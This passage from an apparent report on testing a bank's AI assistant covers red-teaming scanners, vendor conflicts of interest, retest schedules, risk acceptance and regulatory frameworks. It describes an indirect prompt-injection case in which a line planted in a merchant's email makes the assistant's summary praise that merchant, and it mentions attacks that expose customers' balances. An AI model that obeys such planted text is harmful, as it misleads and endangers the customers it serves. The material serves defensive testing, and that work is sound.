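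Open-source projects sometimes change their licences. Garak was first released under the GPL, according to *Garak (software)*, a Wikipedia article copied on wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Garak's developers later moved the tool to the less restrictive Apache 2.0 licence.

*Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, from the investor-research site Sacra, reports that Promptfoo's free plan includes all the evaluation features, vulnerability scanning, the option to run the software on one's own computers, and 10,000 attack probes a month. Companies pay for extras such as shared dashboards and continuous monitoring. The free probes would cover ten scans of 1,000 attempts a month for the bank if each attempt counts as one probe, but only 200 conversations of 50 turns if each message counts.

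The purchase creates a conflict of interest. Companies can use Promptfoo to compare models, including those of OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI now controls which attacks the tool contains and how it grades replies. Promptfoo's developers might know OpenAI's models best and unintentionally write attacks that suit those models. OpenAI could also train its models on new attacks before other developers see them. An evaluator built on an OpenAI model might misjudge replies written in another model's style. There seems to be no public evidence that any of this has happened.

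There is also a good case for the deal, because attacks go out of date quickly and a large company may be able to pay for updates longer than a start-up could. Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI's technology chief for business applications, expects the integration to make reliable applications easier to develop and manage. Companies that would never have installed a scanner may test their agents if the platform already includes one. Ian Webster, one of Promptfoo's founders, argues that agents are becoming harder to check as companies connect them to more data and systems, and that joining OpenAI will speed up his team's work. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the tests accurate, since customers may leave if they are attacked after a scan made their systems look safer than they were.

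Promptfoo's main competitors aren't independent either. Nvidia maintains garak but also develops language models and sells the chips that run them. Microsoft maintains PyRIT and uses the tool's attacks in a testing service on Foundry, its AI platform, as Rubinlake notes.

Open-source guardrails have changed owners too. Protect AI, which released the ProtectAI v2 detector, bought the company behind LLM Guard in 2024. The security company Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI in 2025. The 2025 purchase raises less concern about favouring one model over another, but Palo Alto Networks sells security products that compete with the free tools.

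The bank can check for bias because Promptfoo's code is public. It could also use a second scanner with a different owner and label some replies by hand. Suppose Promptfoo reports an attack success rate of 4% for an OpenAI model and 9% for a competitor's, but the rates based on the hand labels are 6% and 7%. Most of the gap Promptfoo reported then comes from its evaluator, whether through bias or ordinary error, and the bank shouldn't choose a model based on that gap.

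### Who at the bank is responsible

A scan is of little use if nobody acts on the results. The bank should start with an inventory of all its assistants and classifiers, listing the model, guardrails, tools and data sources that each one uses. When researchers publish an attack on a particular model, the bank can then check which of its systems could be affected. Each system also needs a named owner with the authority to switch it off.

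The bank should rerun tests after each change to the assistant, after an incident, and after a new attack is published. It should decide in advance which tests each event requires, so that a team in a hurry can't skip them.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including the evaluator's error rate on the new model's replies |
| New system prompt | The frozen set and the tests of the bank's own rules |
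| New tool | Attempts to misuse the tool from an ordinary customer's account |
| New data source | Attacks hidden in that source, and false alarms on its harmless texts |
| New guardrail version or threshold | Missed attacks and false alarms |
| Published attack | The attack and close variants, on every system it might affect |
| Incident | The same attack, then similar weaknesses in other systems |

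Some changes happen without announcement. For example, a supplier might update a hosted model without changing its name. The bank should therefore also test on fixed dates, perhaps running the frozen set every week and everything else every three months.

Each weakness needs a deadline for fixing it, based on the harm it could cause. If an attack can reveal another customer's balance, the bank might switch off account lookups within hours and allow a week for a permanent fix. If an attack can only make a summary praise a shop, a month may be acceptable. A deadline also lets the bank estimate the cost of waiting. If a weakness leads to one successful attack a week, and each costs $5,000, a 30-day deadline would mean a loss of about $21,000.

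If the bank keeps a function running despite a known weakness, a senior manager other than the owner should accept the remaining risk in writing, since the owner may be under pressure to keep the assistant running. The acceptance should have an end date, or a temporary exception may become permanent.

Here is what the bank's entry for its assistant might look like. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
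|---|---|
| System | Customer-service assistant, release 14 |
| Owner | Anna Novak, head of digital service |
| Model | Supplier's version dated August 3, 2026 |
| Guardrail | Injection detector 2.3 on messages, emails and tool outputs; catches 55% of test attacks and flags 0.2% of harmless texts |
| Can read | Balances, transactions and merchants' emails |
| Can do | Pay approved payees up to $500 a day, after the customer confirms |
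| Last test | September 14, 2026, because of a new email search tool |
| Frozen set | Set 3, garak 0.14.0: ASR 1.2% after hand checks (June: 1.5%) |
| Refreshed set | garak 0.15.0 and 40 attacks written by staff: one new weakness |
| Weakness | A line in a merchant's email can make a summary praise the merchant's shop |
| Temporary measure | Show the original email beside the summary |
| Deadline for a fix | October 14, 2026 |
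| Remaining risk | Accepted until October 14 by David Okoro, director of retail banking; email summaries go offline after that if there is no fix |
| Next full test | December 14, 2026, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Records | Settings, prompts, replies, hand labels and reports, kept for three years |

The entry lists the test set and scanner version next to the ASR, which makes it harder to compare the 1.2% with a result from a different test by mistake. It also states what happens if the deadline passes, so the owner doesn't have to argue for taking the function offline.

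*Garak*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, similarly recommends keeping garak's reports as evidence and checking successful attacks by hand before tracking trends. It warns against comparing pass rates from different versions or using them as the only release gate. The bank should restrict access to these reports because they contain working attacks and may include customers' details.

### What outside rules require

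Most of the outside texts that the bank might consult are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act. Three of its articles deal with testing and monitoring, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They bind the provider, which can be a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name:

- Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. It also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable.
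- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider's measures have to address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, following a written plan.

The Act sets no maximum ASR or minimum number of tests, so the provider chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so more detailed guidance may follow. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but it requires protection against outsiders who exploit a weakness to change a system's outputs, and the attack in the merchant's email fits this description.

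These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing whether someone should get credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

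The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers questions and makes payments that customers request. It probably would be if it began assessing customers' creditworthiness. The bank could reasonably follow the three articles anyway, since the inventory entry already covers much of what they require.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its recommendations include keeping an inventory of AI systems, evaluating their security and documenting the risks that remain. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

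NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides common terms for attacks and defences but no test to pass. NIST has also published NIST AI 800-3, which gives guidance on the statistics of benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's introduction to that guidance, warns that common ways of reporting results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misstate uncertainty. The guidance could help the bank report its ASR properly, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate.

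OWASP's voluntary list for language-model applications describes ten kinds of risk and suggests defences for each. For prompt injection, these include restricting what the model can access, asking a person to approve risky actions and testing with simulated attacks.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it and gives each technique a code. If the bank adds the code for indirect prompt injection to its entry about the merchant's email, its staff can more easily find similar cases elsewhere.

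Scanners often sort their tests by lists of risks, and Promptfoo has a ready-made selection of tests for OWASP's list of risks to agents. Such a selection makes it easier to find gaps in a test plan. However, a report may cover every item on a list with only one weak attack each, so full coverage is not evidence that the assistant resists attacks.

None of these laws, frameworks or catalogues sets a numerical threshold for robustness, so the bank has to choose its own. It might require zero successes in 3,000 attempts for attacks that reveal a balance, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate, and accept a bound of 1% for attacks that elicit share tips. An auditor may ask why the two limits differ, so the bank should justify them in the written record by the harm each failure would cause.
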